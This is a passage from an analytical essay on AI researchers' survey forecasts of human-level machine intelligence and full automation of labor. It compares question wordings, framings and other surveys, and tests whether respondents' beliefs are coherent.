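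If respondents followed the instruction to consider only feasibility when forecasting HLMI, but not when forecasting FAOL, the later FAOL date might include the time that firms, regulators and customers need to accept the machines.

Some of the wording encourages this reading. In the fixed-years version of the 2022 questionnaire, AI Impacts asks how likely it is that HLMI "exists" by a given date, but how likely it is that full automation of labor "will happen". "Exists" suggests a machine in a laboratory, while "will happen" suggests a change in the economy. AI Impacts explains in its FAQ that the survey team also had test respondents talk aloud while they answered, so the team's suspicion about adoption probably has some basis in what people told them, but it has not published how often test respondents read the question this way.

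However, the occupation questions stress feasibility more than the HLMI question does. The instruction appears at the start of the block and again when respondents name a job that will be among the last to be automated: "Remember to consider feasibility, not adoption." HLMI respondents see the instruction only once. Immediately after the repeated instruction, the definition of FAOL refers to machines that "could be built".

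The forecasts for single jobs are also hard to reconcile with the adoption explanation. Replacing every truck driver would take a long time even after the technology worked, because of the cost of new vehicles, safety rules and resistance from drivers. Respondents still gave this an even chance of happening within about 12 years, so they seem to have been thinking mainly about feasibility here. Adoption could explain the later occupation dates only if they switched to thinking about it a few questions later.

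According to Heninger, this explanation implies that employers would keep hiring people for more than 50 years after machines could do anything people do, better and at lower cost. Competition would make that hard to sustain. A firm that automated everything except its chief executive would have to wait for a human to make each major decision, and could lose business to a rival that had automated that job too. Some researchers may expect such a future anyway, since law and custom can hold back competition.

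The existing data could test this explanation more directly, but no one has published such a test. Everyone who forecast FAOL had just given dates for a job they expected to be among the last to be automated, with a fresh reminder about feasibility. If they used the same standard for both, the two forecasts should be close, because FAOL arrives when the last job becomes automatable. If they switched to adoption for FAOL, their FAOL forecast should be much later. This test compares each person's own forecasts, so it doesn't depend on two groups being alike. A small difference would prove little, though, because a job "among the last" isn't necessarily the very last.

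### Tasks as narrow assignments

Machine-learning researchers often use "task" to mean a well-defined problem with a clear measure of success, such as transcribing a recording or classifying an image. Heninger suggests that respondents may think of tasks as narrow and well specified, and of occupations as also including responsibilities too broad or vague to count as tasks. If so, machines could do every task years before they could do every occupation.

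If this explanation is right, respondents should give later dates for open-ended jobs than for jobs that resemble a well-specified task. The four occupations fit this pattern reasonably well. Driving a truck to a given address has a clear goal, while an AI researcher has to decide which questions are worth asking. Surgery is a less clear case, though a surgeon also has to decide whether to operate and what to do when something goes wrong. The jobs that respondents named as among the last to be automated also fit, particularly those in science and management.

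AI research offers the closest comparison, because the survey asks about it both as a task and as a job. The task is to take a one-sentence description of a research question, carry out a study and write a paper that a leading conference could accept. The 50% date for the task is 19 years away, and the date for the job of AI researcher is more than eight years later. The job also includes finding a research question, which is already provided in the task.

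The comparison isn't perfect, because the two questions set different standards. The task counts as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could implement it within a year, and the paper only has to be good enough for a conference. The job requires machines that are better and cheaper than human researchers, so cost and quality could explain some of the delay between the task and the job. They can't explain the gap between HLMI and the job, because HLMI also requires machines to be better and cheaper.

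In another part of the survey, respondents estimated how far AI has come in their own research area and how far it still has to go to reach roughly human level "at the tasks studied in this area". Grace and colleagues extrapolated from the answers and got a median of 19 years, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. One would expect this if respondents read "every task" as the kind of task their field studies, though the similarity could also be a coincidence.

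One question addresses the step from tasks to jobs almost directly. Respondents assume that HLMI will exist at some point and estimate how likely it is that machines will then become "vastly better than humans at all professions". In 2023 the median answer was 10% within two years of HLMI and 60% within thirty.

Machines that are vastly better at every profession would more than satisfy the definition of FAOL, so the 60% can serve as a minimum. If it applies to HLMI arriving within 20 years, which had an average chance of 34.7%, the chance of FAOL within 50 years should be at least

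0.60 × 34.7% ≈ 21%

The average answer for FAOL within 50 years was 24.7%, just above this minimum. The two sets of forecasts are therefore compatible if researchers think that some professions could remain unautomated for decades after HLMI. But the question doesn't show that they think this, because people may have given low answers due to the word "vastly": "vastly better" is a much higher bar than "better".

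The narrow reading explains more of these results than any of the others, but a large share of respondents would have to assume that "task" means a well-specified task. The definition contains no such limit. The questionnaire's wording is "every task", and it compares machines with human workers, whose work is full of vague responsibilities.

### Thinking about the hardest job first

The questions that come before FAOL may affect respondents' forecasts, as may its definition. Respondents first forecast when four jobs will be automated, then try to think of the job that will be automated last and forecast that one too, so they already have a hard case in mind when they reach FAOL. In 2016 and 2022, respondents who were asked about HLMI forecast it first, and nothing prompted them to look for the hardest task.

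This matters because a milestone that includes everything depends on its slowest part. Suppose ten difficult jobs each have a 90% chance of being automatable by a certain year, and that the chances are independent. The chance that all ten are automatable by then is only

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

If ten jobs each had an independent 90% chance of being automated by a given date, someone who pictures a typical job would answer close to 90%, while someone who considers all ten should answer 35%. The true difference would be smaller because real jobs are not independent, and one advance in AI could automate many of them.

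If FAOL respondents have the hardest job in mind, their FAOL forecasts should move with their forecasts for that job. Grace and colleagues ran Yuen's test on the forecasts for single jobs as well as on those for HLMI and FAOL:

| Milestone | Fall in years to a 50% chance, 2022 to 2023 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.4 |
| Retail salesperson | 3.5 | 1.0 to 5.9 |
| Surgeon | 5.9 | 0.3 to 11.6 |
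| HLMI | 12.5 | 7.6 to 17.4 |
| AI researcher | 21.8 | 8.6 to 35.1 |
| Job named as among the last | 31.7 | 4.5 to 59.0 |
| FAOL | 37.5 | 13.1 to 62.0 |

The FAOL forecast moved about as far as the forecast for the job that respondents named themselves, and much further than those for driving or sales. That fits the explanation, but the intervals for the last three rows are very wide. Forecasts of distant dates can also fall by more years, so the forecasts for these milestones might have moved by similar amounts even if respondents had considered them separately.

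HLMI respondents, however, may not have been thinking of the hardest tasks. The 2023 forecasts put a solution to a long-standing mathematical problem three years later than HLMI, even though machines can't do every task before they can do that one. But three years is a small difference for a question with about 250 answers. HLMI also only requires machines to outperform human workers, who had not solved those problems either. As Heninger notes, most people who forecast HLMI were not asked about the mathematical problem, so few of them can have contradicted themselves.

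Having to think of a job that is hard to automate can't explain the whole gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts. Respondents forecast when surgeons and AI researchers will be automated before the survey asks them to name a job that will be among the last, and both of those forecasts are already later than the one for HLMI. Thinking of a hard job could explain much of the further delay between the forecasts for AI researchers and FAOL. The existing data don't show how much, because everyone who forecast FAOL first answered the same series of questions about jobs. Only an experiment that gives some people the FAOL question on its own could separate the effect of the series from the effect of the word "occupation".

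### Reluctance to imagine machines in every job

Some commentators suspect that people forecast late dates for FAOL because they don't want to accept what it involves. Machines that can do every job can also run companies, command armies and govern countries, which conflicts with many researchers' view of AI as a tool under human control.

HLMI also involves machines deciding what a company or a government should do, since that is a task. So reluctance can explain the gap only if respondents notice this implication when asked about "all occupations" but miss it when asked about "every task". The 49 people who named a management job as among the last may have had this in mind, but managing people is also open-ended work, which would come late under the narrow reading of "task".

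Grace and colleagues report that elsewhere in the survey, between 38% and 51% of the researchers, depending on the question, put the risk of extinction or something equally bad from advanced AI at 10% or higher. People willing to consider outcomes so much worse than FAOL are unlikely to avoid giving it an early date just because they find it disturbing.

A more ordinary bias may have affected the dates for AI researchers, the occupation that respondents put later than the other three. The respondents are AI researchers themselves, so they know how much of their work is hard to describe, and they know far less about what truck drivers and surgeons do. They might also prefer to think of themselves as difficult to replace. If surgeons answered the same questions and put surgery last, that would point to bias, but ESPAI surveys only AI researchers.

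### Heninger's test of the example tasks

Heninger proposes using data that AI Impacts has already collected to test whether respondents' interpretation of "task" affects their forecasts. In 2023, each respondent made forecasts for four tasks chosen at random from a list of 39. If people are unsure what "all tasks" includes, they may treat the tasks they have seen as typical. Those who saw only fairly easy tasks should then give earlier dates for HLMI than those who saw at least one very hard task.

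The test works only if respondents see the examples before they forecast HLMI, but in the first two waves they did not. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* puts HLMI on the first of seven pages and lists the narrower tasks on the fifth, and the 2022 questionnaire uses the same order. The gap between HLMI and FAOL appeared in both waves, so examples of easy tasks can't have created it.

Heninger describes the tasks as coming before HLMI. That may be true of 2023, when the team changed the order and flow of the questions, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Anyone running the test should first confirm the order in AI Impacts' published survey map. Even if the tasks did come first that year, putting them there seems to have made little difference to the gap, because the ratio between the waits for FAOL and HLMI barely changed from 2022 to 2023.

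The survey also gave tasks to people in the FAOL group. In 2023, each of the 39 tasks received about 250 answers and each person forecast four tasks, so roughly 2,440 people must have forecast tasks. Only 1,714 gave usable forecasts for HLMI, so many of the others must have come from the FAOL group. If the tasks came first, both groups saw them, so the series of occupations was still the main difference in what the two groups had read.

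The 2023 sample is large enough for a useful test. Six of the 39 tasks had combined 50% dates more than ten years away. If each task was equally likely to appear, the chance that a respondent saw none of the six was

(33 × 32 × 31 × 30) / (39 × 38 × 37 × 36) ≈ 50%

This would divide the HLMI respondents into two groups of about 860 each, one with at least one hard example and one without. The standard error of the difference between their average probabilities would be at most about 2.4 percentage points, so the test could detect a difference of around five points, about a quarter of the 22-point gap between HLMI and FAOL at 20 years.

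The analyst should classify tasks as hard or easy by the combined forecasts, not by each respondent's own. Someone who is optimistic about AI will give early dates for both the example tasks and HLMI, which would produce a correlation even if the examples had no influence. The 2016 and 2022 data could be used to check the method. In those waves, the task questions came after the HLMI question, so the tasks a person received should not affect their HLMI forecast.

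AI Impacts has released the anonymised answers, but no one appears to have published the test. If harder examples led to later HLMI dates, that would be good evidence that respondents don't have a fixed idea of what "all tasks" includes. Heninger points out that this result still wouldn't settle whether to prefer the FAOL forecast. If the examples made no difference, respondents could still have come to the survey with a shared, narrow idea of what a task is.

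## What surveys with other definitions found

Both ESPAI milestones require machines to do everything. Other surveys have used less demanding definitions, such as machines doing most jobs or only cognitive tasks. But those surveys also had different respondents in different years, and none randomly assigned respondents to definitions as ESPAI does. When two of these surveys disagree, the cause may be the wording, the respondents or the state of AI at the time, and the published results aren't enough to separate these effects.

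### Asking about most professions

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a survey from 2012 and 2013 that used the term HLMI before ESPAI did. The survey defined HLMI as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a ..." Like FAOL, this definition is about jobs, but it is easier to meet because machines only have to match a typical worker in most professions, regardless of what the machines cost.

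The question used the fixed-probabilities framing and included the assumption that science continues undisturbed. Respondents could choose any year up to 5000 or "never". Of the 549 people invited, 170 responded. The largest group was 72 people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), and only 29 came from a list of the 100 most cited AI authors. The median 50% date was 2040 overall and between 2040 and 2050 in each of the four groups surveyed.

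So a question about jobs doesn't always produce a date in the next century. The assumption about science, which the FAOL question lacks, may have led to earlier dates, but the word "most" is the more obvious difference. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have explained that word, because it could mean most professions or the professions in which most people work. If 20 out of 100 professions employed 60% of all workers, machines that could do only those 20 would satisfy the second meaning but fall far short of the first.

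Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, repeated the definition and the three probabilities in January and February 2017, about eight months after the first ESPAI wave. The respondents were 200 authors from two AI conferences, 101 robotics experts and 548 readers of a news article about a poker-playing AI. They chose from six years between 2025 and 2100, "after 2100" and "never". The table compares their median answers with those from the 2012–13 survey and from the fixed-probabilities half of ESPAI:

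| Milestone and respondents | Years to a 10% chance | Years to a 50% chance | Years to a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most professions, 2012–13, all respondents | 10 | 28 | 63 |
| Most professions, 2013, most cited authors | 11 | 37 | 57 |
| Most professions, 2017, AI experts | 18 | 44 | 92 |
| Most professions, 2017, robotics experts | 16 | 48 | 101 |
| Most professions, 2017, news readers | 9 | 22 | 43 |
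| All tasks, ESPAI 2016 | 15 | 40 | 100 |
| All occupations, ESPAI 2016 | 50 | 90 | 200 |

(The first row counts from 2012. The 92 and 101 years in Walsh's results fall after 2100, the last year on the list, so they depend on an unstated assumption about what "after 2100" means.)

Walsh's AI experts gave almost the same answers about most professions as ESPAI respondents gave about all tasks. Both groups had published at leading AI conferences, answered within a year of each other, and gave years for fixed probabilities. No other outside survey matches ESPAI so closely. The comparison suggests that changing "all" to "most" could remove the whole delay that appears when ESPAI respondents are asked about occupations instead of tasks.

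Walsh's respondents had also just thought about many jobs. Before the HLMI question, they judged whether each of 70 occupations was at risk of automation in the next two decades. Each page mixed five occupations that an earlier study's model had rated high-risk with five it had rated low-risk. The AI experts considered 31 of the 70 at risk on average, so they had plenty of difficult jobs in mind when they reached the HLMI question, as FAOL respondents do. But they could set those jobs aside because the question was about "most professions". Thinking about hard jobs may lead people to forecast later dates only when the definition includes those jobs.

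The news readers expected a 50% chance of human-level AI in half the time that the AI experts did, although both groups were surveyed in the same weeks with the same definition. This gap is as large as the effect of framing in 2023, so a twofold difference between surveys of different groups is weak evidence that wording affected the forecasts.

The "never" box also provides evidence on whether fixed probabilities hide people's doubts. Müller and Bostrom report that 28 of their 170 respondents (16.5%) ticked it for a 90% chance of HLMI. In 2023, when ESPAI respondents had to type the word themselves, only about four of 875 did. Growing optimism over the decade between the surveys is unlikely to explain such a large difference on its own. In a 2016 poll by Oren Etzioni that Walsh describes, a quarter of 80 leading AI researchers chose "never" from a list of four answers, though the question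 was about superintelligence, a much harder milestone. Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their medians, which can only have made their 90% date of 2075 earlier.

### Asking about a share of all tasks

In the summer of 2018, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee approached randomly chosen attendees at ICML, IJCAI and a conference on human-level AI, and 164 people completed their survey. The survey, reported in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), used percentages of human tasks instead of "most". It defined human tasks as "all unique tasks that humans are currently paid to do". A job consists of several tasks, so an AI system might do half of a lawyer's tasks without replacing the lawyer.

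Respondents forecast when it would be feasible for AI systems to do 50%, 90% and 99% of these tasks at least as well as a typical human. For the two higher shares, they gave one forecast for many specialised systems working collectively and another for a single broad system. The median answers were:

| Share of tasks | Type of system | Years to a 10% chance | Years to a 50% chance | Years to a 90% chance |
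|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Many specialised systems | 5 | 10 | 28.5 |
| 90% | Many specialised systems | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| 90% | One broad system | 15 | 32.5 | 60 |
| 99% | Many specialised systems | 25 | 50 | 99 |
| 99% | One broad system | 30 | 50 | 100 |

The same people answered all five questions, so differences between respondents can't explain the pattern. For specialised systems, the typical respondent expected going from 90% to 99% of tasks to take as long as reaching 90%. More people also doubted that the higher shares were possible. Fifteen gave dates more than 5,000 years away for 99% of tasks, compared with six for 90% of tasks with specialised systems. Gruetzemacher and colleagues treated such dates as "never".

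However, the questions came in ascending order. Someone who has just given a date for 90% of tasks can see that the date for 99% should be later, and may add some years for that reason alone. If each person had seen only one percentage, the dates for the different percentages might have been closer together.

The answers about 99% of tasks raise doubts about how literally ESPAI respondents take "every task". HLMI should come no earlier than machines that can do 99% of tasks, because it requires machines to do every task, and to do them better and more cheaply than human workers rather than just as well as a typical human. But the 2016 ESPAI medians for HLMI were 15 years for a 10% chance and 40 years for a 50% chance, while the medians for 99% of tasks, from the survey two years later, were 25 and 50 years. Including people from the human-level AI conference doesn't explain the difference,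 since they were more optimistic than the other attendees and would have made the 99% date earlier.

A rough calculation shows that a small difference in how strictly people interpret "all" could produce a large gap. Between 90% and 99%, the share of tasks left to humans falls to a tenth and the wait doubles. If every further tenfold cut also doubled it, the number of years until a 50% chance would be

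T(r) = 25 × 2^(log₁₀(0.1/r))

where r is the share left to humans. This gives 40 years, the 2016 ESPAI median for all tasks, when r is about 2%. It gives 90 years, the median for all occupations, when r is about 0.14%. One group might therefore have been picturing about 98% of human work and the other nearly 99.9%. This is only an illustration, since the formula is based on two answers and doesn't fit the third very well. It predicts about 15 years for half of all tasks, while respondents said 10.

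Zhang and colleagues set a similar threshold in 2019 but got a different result. They asked when machines would collectively be able to do "almost all tasks (>90% of all tasks) that are economically relevant" better than the median person paid to do each one. The combined forecast of the 289 newly contacted researchers reached 50% in 2060, 41 years after the survey. When the team applied the same method to the 2016 answers about "every task", it got 2058, 42 years after that survey. The forecast wait was therefore about the same whether the question required every task or just over 90% of them.

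The gap between the 41-year wait in this survey and the 25-year wait in the previous year's survey is also surprising, since both asked about roughly 90% of tasks. Some of the difference probably comes from the form of the question. Zhang and colleagues gave about half of their respondents fixed years, which led to later dates, while Gruetzemacher and colleagues used only fixed probabilities for these forecasts. More than a quarter of Gruetzemacher and colleagues' respondents also came from the more optimistic conference.

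Zhang and colleagues showed the original "every task" wording to 49 recontacted respondents, who gave a 50% date of 2076. That is 16 years later than the date new respondents gave for the easier milestone. In 2016, the same 49 people had given 2062, four years later than the full sample, so the stricter definition might account for about 12 of the 16 years. But the group is very small, and even the 14-year change in its own forecast was not statistically significant.

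These results would be consistent if people paid attention to the exact share of tasks mainly when they saw several shares in a row. Someone who reads only "every task" may picture much the same thing as someone who reads only "almost all tasks." The Centre for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence*, which reports a survey of the American public with a similar "almost all tasks" definition, notes that the researchers surveyed in 2016 were given a stricter one. Someone comparing the two questionnaires would easily see the difference, but each respondent saw only one questionnaire.

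### Leaving out physical work

In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel about AGI in the eighth wave of the survey, from 20 April to 11 May. Its definition covers every primarily non-physical occupation. In each one, a commercially available AI system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Running the system can cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labor. (A footnote to the results refers to "top human performance" instead of the 90th percentile, so anyone quoting them should use the full definition.)

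This definition is strict about occupations but lenient about the tasks within them. If FAOL seems far away because every job includes some vague responsibilities that machines will struggle with, those responsibilities can fall within the 10% of tasks that this definition doesn't require machines to do.

Panelists first gave the probability that more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists before 2100. They then gave the year they expected this, assuming it happens. The median expert gave a probability of 80% and a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

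The 2050 date isn't directly comparable with ESPAI's 50% dates, because it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree by 2100. Including that chance gives

P(AGI by 2050) = 0.80 × 50% = 40%

P(AGI by 2065) = 0.80 × 75% = 60%

A straight line between these points reaches 50% in about 2057. This date is approximate because the calculation multiplies medians from two separate questions. The panel might also take some time to agree that AGI exists after it has arrived. Even so, a definition that includes the words "every" and "occupation" produced a date almost 60 years earlier than the 2023 survey's date for FAOL.

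Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, used a definition closer to ESPAI's definition of HLMI but added the word "cognitive". They asked for the year by which there is a 50% probability that machines can do "every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers." The survey ran on the website AI Digest from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents, though every question was optional. The median answer was 2030, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

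The research group Epoch AI describes this milestone in ESPAI's original wording, which doesn't include the word "cognitive", and comments that it seems to include robotics. But the question that Binksmith and colleagues published does include the word, as does the copy on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Year of machine intelligence outperforming humans*. The 2030 date should therefore not be cited as a forecast for physical work.

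That date is 17 years earlier than the 2023 ESPAI date for HLMI, but the choice of respondents probably accounts for more of the difference than the word "cognitive" does. The organisers recruited people through Twitter, a mailing list and their own networks. Epoch AI reports that about a quarter of the respondents had no professional or academic experience in AI, and that most of the others had five years or less. Epoch AI also describes the respondents' views as fairly common among people who work on AI safety.

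*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* (2026) gives some idea of how much physical work matters to the forecasts. In February 2026, 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk estimated when AI would be able to "fully automate the vast majority (>90%) of roles in the 2025 economy". The rest of the definition closely follows FAOL, including the instruction to consider feasibility and not adoption. The median date for a 50% chance was 2033, and no one gave a date later than 2045.

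Several respondents commented that including physical jobs had made their forecasts later. One would have forecast AGI one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer jobs. For someone with the median forecast of about seven years, this would mean that including physical work makes the wait 1.2 to 1.75 times as long. In ESPAI's 2023 forecasts, the wait for FAOL was 3.9 times as long as the wait for HLMI. One respondent's estimate is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the early dates that ESPAI respondents gave for robotics tasks.

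### The definitions side by side

The table lists the main definitions by date. Some figures are medians of individual answers and others come from combined curves, so small differences mean little.

| Survey | What machines must be able to do | Physical work | Years to a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Most professions | Included | 28 |
| 2016, ESPAI | Every task | Included | 45 |
| 2016, ESPAI | Every occupation | Included | 122 |
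| 2017, AI experts | Most professions | Included | 44 |
| 2018, specialised systems | 90% of tasks | Included | 25 |
| 2018, specialised systems | 99% of tasks | Included | 50 |
| 2019, new respondents | More than 90% of tasks | Included | 41 |
| 2023, ESPAI | Every task | Included | 24 |
| 2023, ESPAI | Every occupation | Included | 93 |
| 2024–25, AI Digest | Every cognitive task | Left out | 5 |
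| February 2026, AI safety leaders | More than 90% of occupations | Included | 7 |
| April–May 2026, expert panel | 90% of tasks in every non-physical occupation | Left out | 31 |

The two 2026 surveys were only a few months apart, but the expert panel forecast a wait more than four times as long as the AI safety leaders did, even though the panel's definition left out physical work. That definition was harder to meet in other ways, since it covered every non-physical occupation and required machines to beat very good professionals. People who lead AI safety organisations are also more likely than other experts to expect AGI soon, because that expectation is one reason to enter the field.

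Readers of the AI safety leaders' results disagreed about how much the wording mattered. One compared the results with the 2023 ESPAI forecasts and suggested that replacing "all" with "90%" had made the respondents' dates about ten times less spread out. Another thought the difference came mostly from surveying different people. The 2018 answers support the second explanation for the dates themselves, though not necessarily for their spread. If going from 90% to 99% doubles the wait, the AI safety leaders' date would move from 2033 to about 2040. A second doubling, for 99.9%, would move it to about 2054, more than 60 years before ESPAI's date for FAOL.

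Apart from FAOL, no definition in the table has a wait of more than 50 years. The other definitions based on jobs have waits of 7 to 44 years, so asking about jobs instead of tasks can't explain the late FAOL dates on its own. Requiring machines to do everything can't either, because HLMI also requires that. FAOL is the only definition here that covers every occupation, physical or not, and leaves no part of any job to humans. None of the other surveys asked about that combination, so they provide no independent check on the 2116 date.

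## Judging whether researchers' beliefs about timing are coherent

A person's forecasts are coherent if they are consistent with one another under the rules of probability. In the paper on the 2016 wave, Grace and colleagues describe an ideal forecaster who has one cumulative distribution for an event and takes every answer from it. Such a forecaster can still be wrong, because someone who is certain that HLMI will arrive in 2031 is coherent even if it doesn't arrive that year.

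Two rules follow for the ESPAI questions. The framing rule links years and probabilities. If F(20) is the chance of HLMI within 20 years, and T(50%) is the number of years until the chance reaches 50%, then

F(20) ≥ 50% exactly when T(50%) ≤ 20

A researcher who gives HLMI a 30% chance within 20 years can't coherently put the 50% date 20 years away. The implication rule, already applied to HLMI and FAOL, covers pairs of different events. If one event guarantees another, the second must be at least as probable as the first by every date.

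### Contradictions in one person's answers

No ESPAI respondent can be checked against the framing rule, because nobody forecasts the same milestone in both framings. Nobody forecasts both HLMI and FAOL either, but people who forecast FAOL also forecast four single occupations, all of which FAOL includes by definition. Anyone who gave FAOL an earlier date than one of those occupations would break the implication rule. No one appears to have published a count of such cases. The published counts cover contradictions within a single set of three answers, where the probability of a milestone falls as time passes.

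In the paper on the 2023 wave, Grace and colleagues report that 206 of 2,752 respondents (7.5%) gave falling probabilities at least once, although the number is 196 elsewhere in the appendix. In 2022, 38 of 711 (5.3%) did. The team removed these answers, so they can't have caused the gaps in the published forecasts.

But passing this check is only weak evidence that a respondent's beliefs are coherent. Any three probabilities that never decrease over time fit some possible curve, so a respondent who typed 10%, 30% and 50% without much thought would pass as easily as one who had worked out a full forecast.

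### What random assignment adds

Some researchers' answers must depend on the framing. In 2023, the average chance of HLMI within 20 years was at least 15.3 percentage points higher under fixed probabilities, far more than sampling error can explain. If every researcher had a settled curve and reported it faithfully in either framing, the two groups' forecasts would have matched apart from sampling error, because random assignment would have given the groups similar collections of curves.

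The size of the difference also sets a minimum for how many people that is. If the framing changes the answers of a share s of respondents, and no one's answer changes by more than m percentage points, then

s ≥ 15.3 / m

Even if the framing could move a person from 0% to 100%, it would have to affect at least 15% of respondents. If it moves nobody by more than 30 points, it must affect more than half. It might also shift everyone by about 15 points. The averages don't show which of these cases is true or who is affected, and some people may even shift in the opposite direction.

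The same reasoning applies to tasks and occupations only if machines that can do every task could also do every occupation. Among respondents asked about fixed years, the average probability of HLMI within 20 years was 22.4 percentage points higher than that of FAOL. If HLMI guarantees FAOL, at least 22% of respondents would have broken the implication rule had they answered both questions as the two groups did. Otherwise, the same answers could all come from coherent people.

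Other questions in the survey give a clearer example of one event implying another. In 2022, AI Impacts asked some respondents for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. It asked others for the probability that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI. The second scenario is a special case of the first, yet respondents gave it a median probability of 10%, compared with 5% for the first.

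AI Impacts gives two possible reasons. One is the representativeness heuristic, a tendency to judge a detailed scenario as likely because it matches a familiar picture. The other is noise, since different people answered each question and there is "no logical requirement that their answers cohere." That is true of any two individuals, but if everyone in a population is coherent, large random samples from it should also follow the implication rule, apart from sampling error.

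The 2022 groups had only 149 and 162 people, compared with 1,321 and 661 in 2023. In 2023, 47% gave the general scenario a chance of 10% or more, and 51% gave the special case a chance that high. The order is still wrong, but the difference is 1.7 standard errors, so chance could explain it. The timing gaps are far too large to be due to chance.

### Answers constructed on the spot

The framing gap may arise because many researchers have no settled forecast for HLMI and form one while answering the survey. Their forecasts would then depend partly on details of the question, such as the years it lists or the requirement to name a date for a 90% chance.

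In the survey by Grace and colleagues, only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would be developed. The team cites this as evidence that the survey did not mainly attract people with strong views about the future of AI, though people can hold strong views without having thought a great deal about them. The figure also makes it less likely that most respondents had already worked out a probability for every decade.

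Respondents also seem not to know how widely their colleagues disagree. In 2023, 671 people said how much they differed from the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. Only 10% said "a lot", while 44% said "not much". Yet among respondents who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years, the middle 70% of answers for a 50% chance of HLMI ranged from 7 to 50 years. Researchers who regularly compared forecasts would probably have noticed a spread that wide.

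In the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues tested whether people who expected human-level machine intelligence early also gave early dates for narrower milestones, such as writing a bestseller. They found no significant correlation. One would expect some correlation if people derived all their forecasts from a general view of how fast AI is moving, so the result fits the idea that people answer each question separately. But a person might also coherently expect slow progress in robotics and fast progress elsewhere.

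Adamczewski acknowledges that, given the large effects of wording, one could call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that experts disagree. A milder reading is that researchers' beliefs are vague. A researcher might think that the chance of human-level AI will reach 50% between 15 and 40 years from now, but find no date in that range much more convincing than another. If asked when the chance will reach 50%, she might say in 20 years, but if asked for the chance within 20 years, she might say 30%. The two answers are inconsistent, but neither misrepresents what she thinks.

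If people construct their forecasts on the spot, the framing gap should be smaller among those who have thought a great deal about the subject. The 2023 data could be used for a rough test, but no one appears to have published one. If these people were spread evenly through the survey, about 130 of them forecast HLMI, or 65 in each framing. With groups that small, the standard error of the difference could be as large as 8.8 points, so even a 15-point gap might be hard to detect. Including people who had thought "a lot" about the subject would reduce the error by enlarging the groups.

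### A settled belief with a biased report

Alternatively, researchers may have settled beliefs, and the framing may push their reports in a predictable direction, like a bathroom scale that adds two kilograms to every reading. The scale gives the wrong weights, but it still ranks people correctly and shows any change in weight.

Fixed years led to later dates for HLMI in every survey that compared the two framings, which fits this reading. So does the 2023 finding that the effect on the odds was broadly similar for sceptics and optimists. But the usual effect on narrower milestones disappeared in 2019, when the survey offered nearer years, so any bias must depend on the details of the questionnaire as well as on the framing.

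The best way to look for settled beliefs is to ask the same people again. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues recontacted the 352 respondents from 2016 and could match 49 HLMI forecasts. These people saw the same definition and the same framing as before. The new definition, with its threshold of 90% of tasks, went only to researchers who had not taken part in 2016. Their median answers were:

| | 2016 | 2019 |
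|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance (27 people) | 17 | 20 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 47 | 40 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 97 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years (22 people) | 2% | 1% |
| Chance within 20 years | 10% | 4% |
| Chance within 40 years | 22% | 10% |

The forecasts of people who gave years barely changed overall, and a test found no consistent change in either direction (p = 0.86). The people who gave probabilities cut them by half or more (p = 0.026). If both groups had settled beliefs and a constant bias, their forecasts should have changed in the same way, since both had seen the same three years of AI research.

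This is only weak evidence against a constant bias. Holm's correction for two tests requires the smaller p-value to be 0.025 or less, and this result just misses that threshold. No one has tested whether the two groups' changes differ. The people who returned were also less likely to have been undergraduates in Asia (14%, compared with 29% of those who did not respond).

Individuals' answers can change even when the median is stable. In the group that gave years, the mean number of years until a 90% chance fell from 11,315 to 625, while the median rose slightly. At least one person must have cut their answer by more than 10,000 years, though that person may have just found a different way to express "almost never". Zhang and colleagues don't report a correlation between each person's 2016 and 2019 answers. It would be more informative, because it would show whether the people who gave early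 dates in 2016 still did so in 2019.

The recontacted people also forecast narrower milestones again, and those who answered in years gave later dates than before (p = 0.042). But these questions had been reworded to be about public achievement instead of feasibility, so people may have given later dates without changing their minds.

### Coherent beliefs about different events

Researchers' beliefs could also be coherent if they understand the two milestones differently. This would explain the difference between forecasts about tasks and occupations much better than the difference between answers given as years and as probabilities. If respondents think of tasks as narrow assignments, as some of their other forecasts suggest, they can consistently give an early date for HLMI and a late one for FAOL.

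The definition can't explain the framing gap, because people in both framings read the same one. It also can't fully make the FAOL forecasts coherent, because the most optimistic respondents gave FAOL a much lower chance within 50 years when asked about fixed years than when asked about fixed probabilities, even though everyone had read the same description of occupations.

The evidence suggests that the two gaps have different causes. The most plausible cause of the framing gap is that researchers have vague beliefs, which the question helps to shape, perhaps combined with a consistent bias. These two causes are hard to separate, because people who form their answers on the spot can all be pushed in the same direction. Different understandings of the milestones probably matter more for the larger gap between tasks and occupations, but the survey didn't ask people what they had in mind.

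### Comparisons that survive the framing effect

A biased forecast can still be useful for comparisons. Suppose a framing multiplies everyone's expected wait W by some factor b. The ratio between two waves is then

(b × W₂₀₂₃) / (b × W₂₀₂₂) = W₂₀₂₃ / W₂₀₂₂

and the bias cancels, provided that it stayed the same. The 2022 and 2023 surveys were only about 14 months apart and used nearly identical questions, so this is a reasonable assumption.

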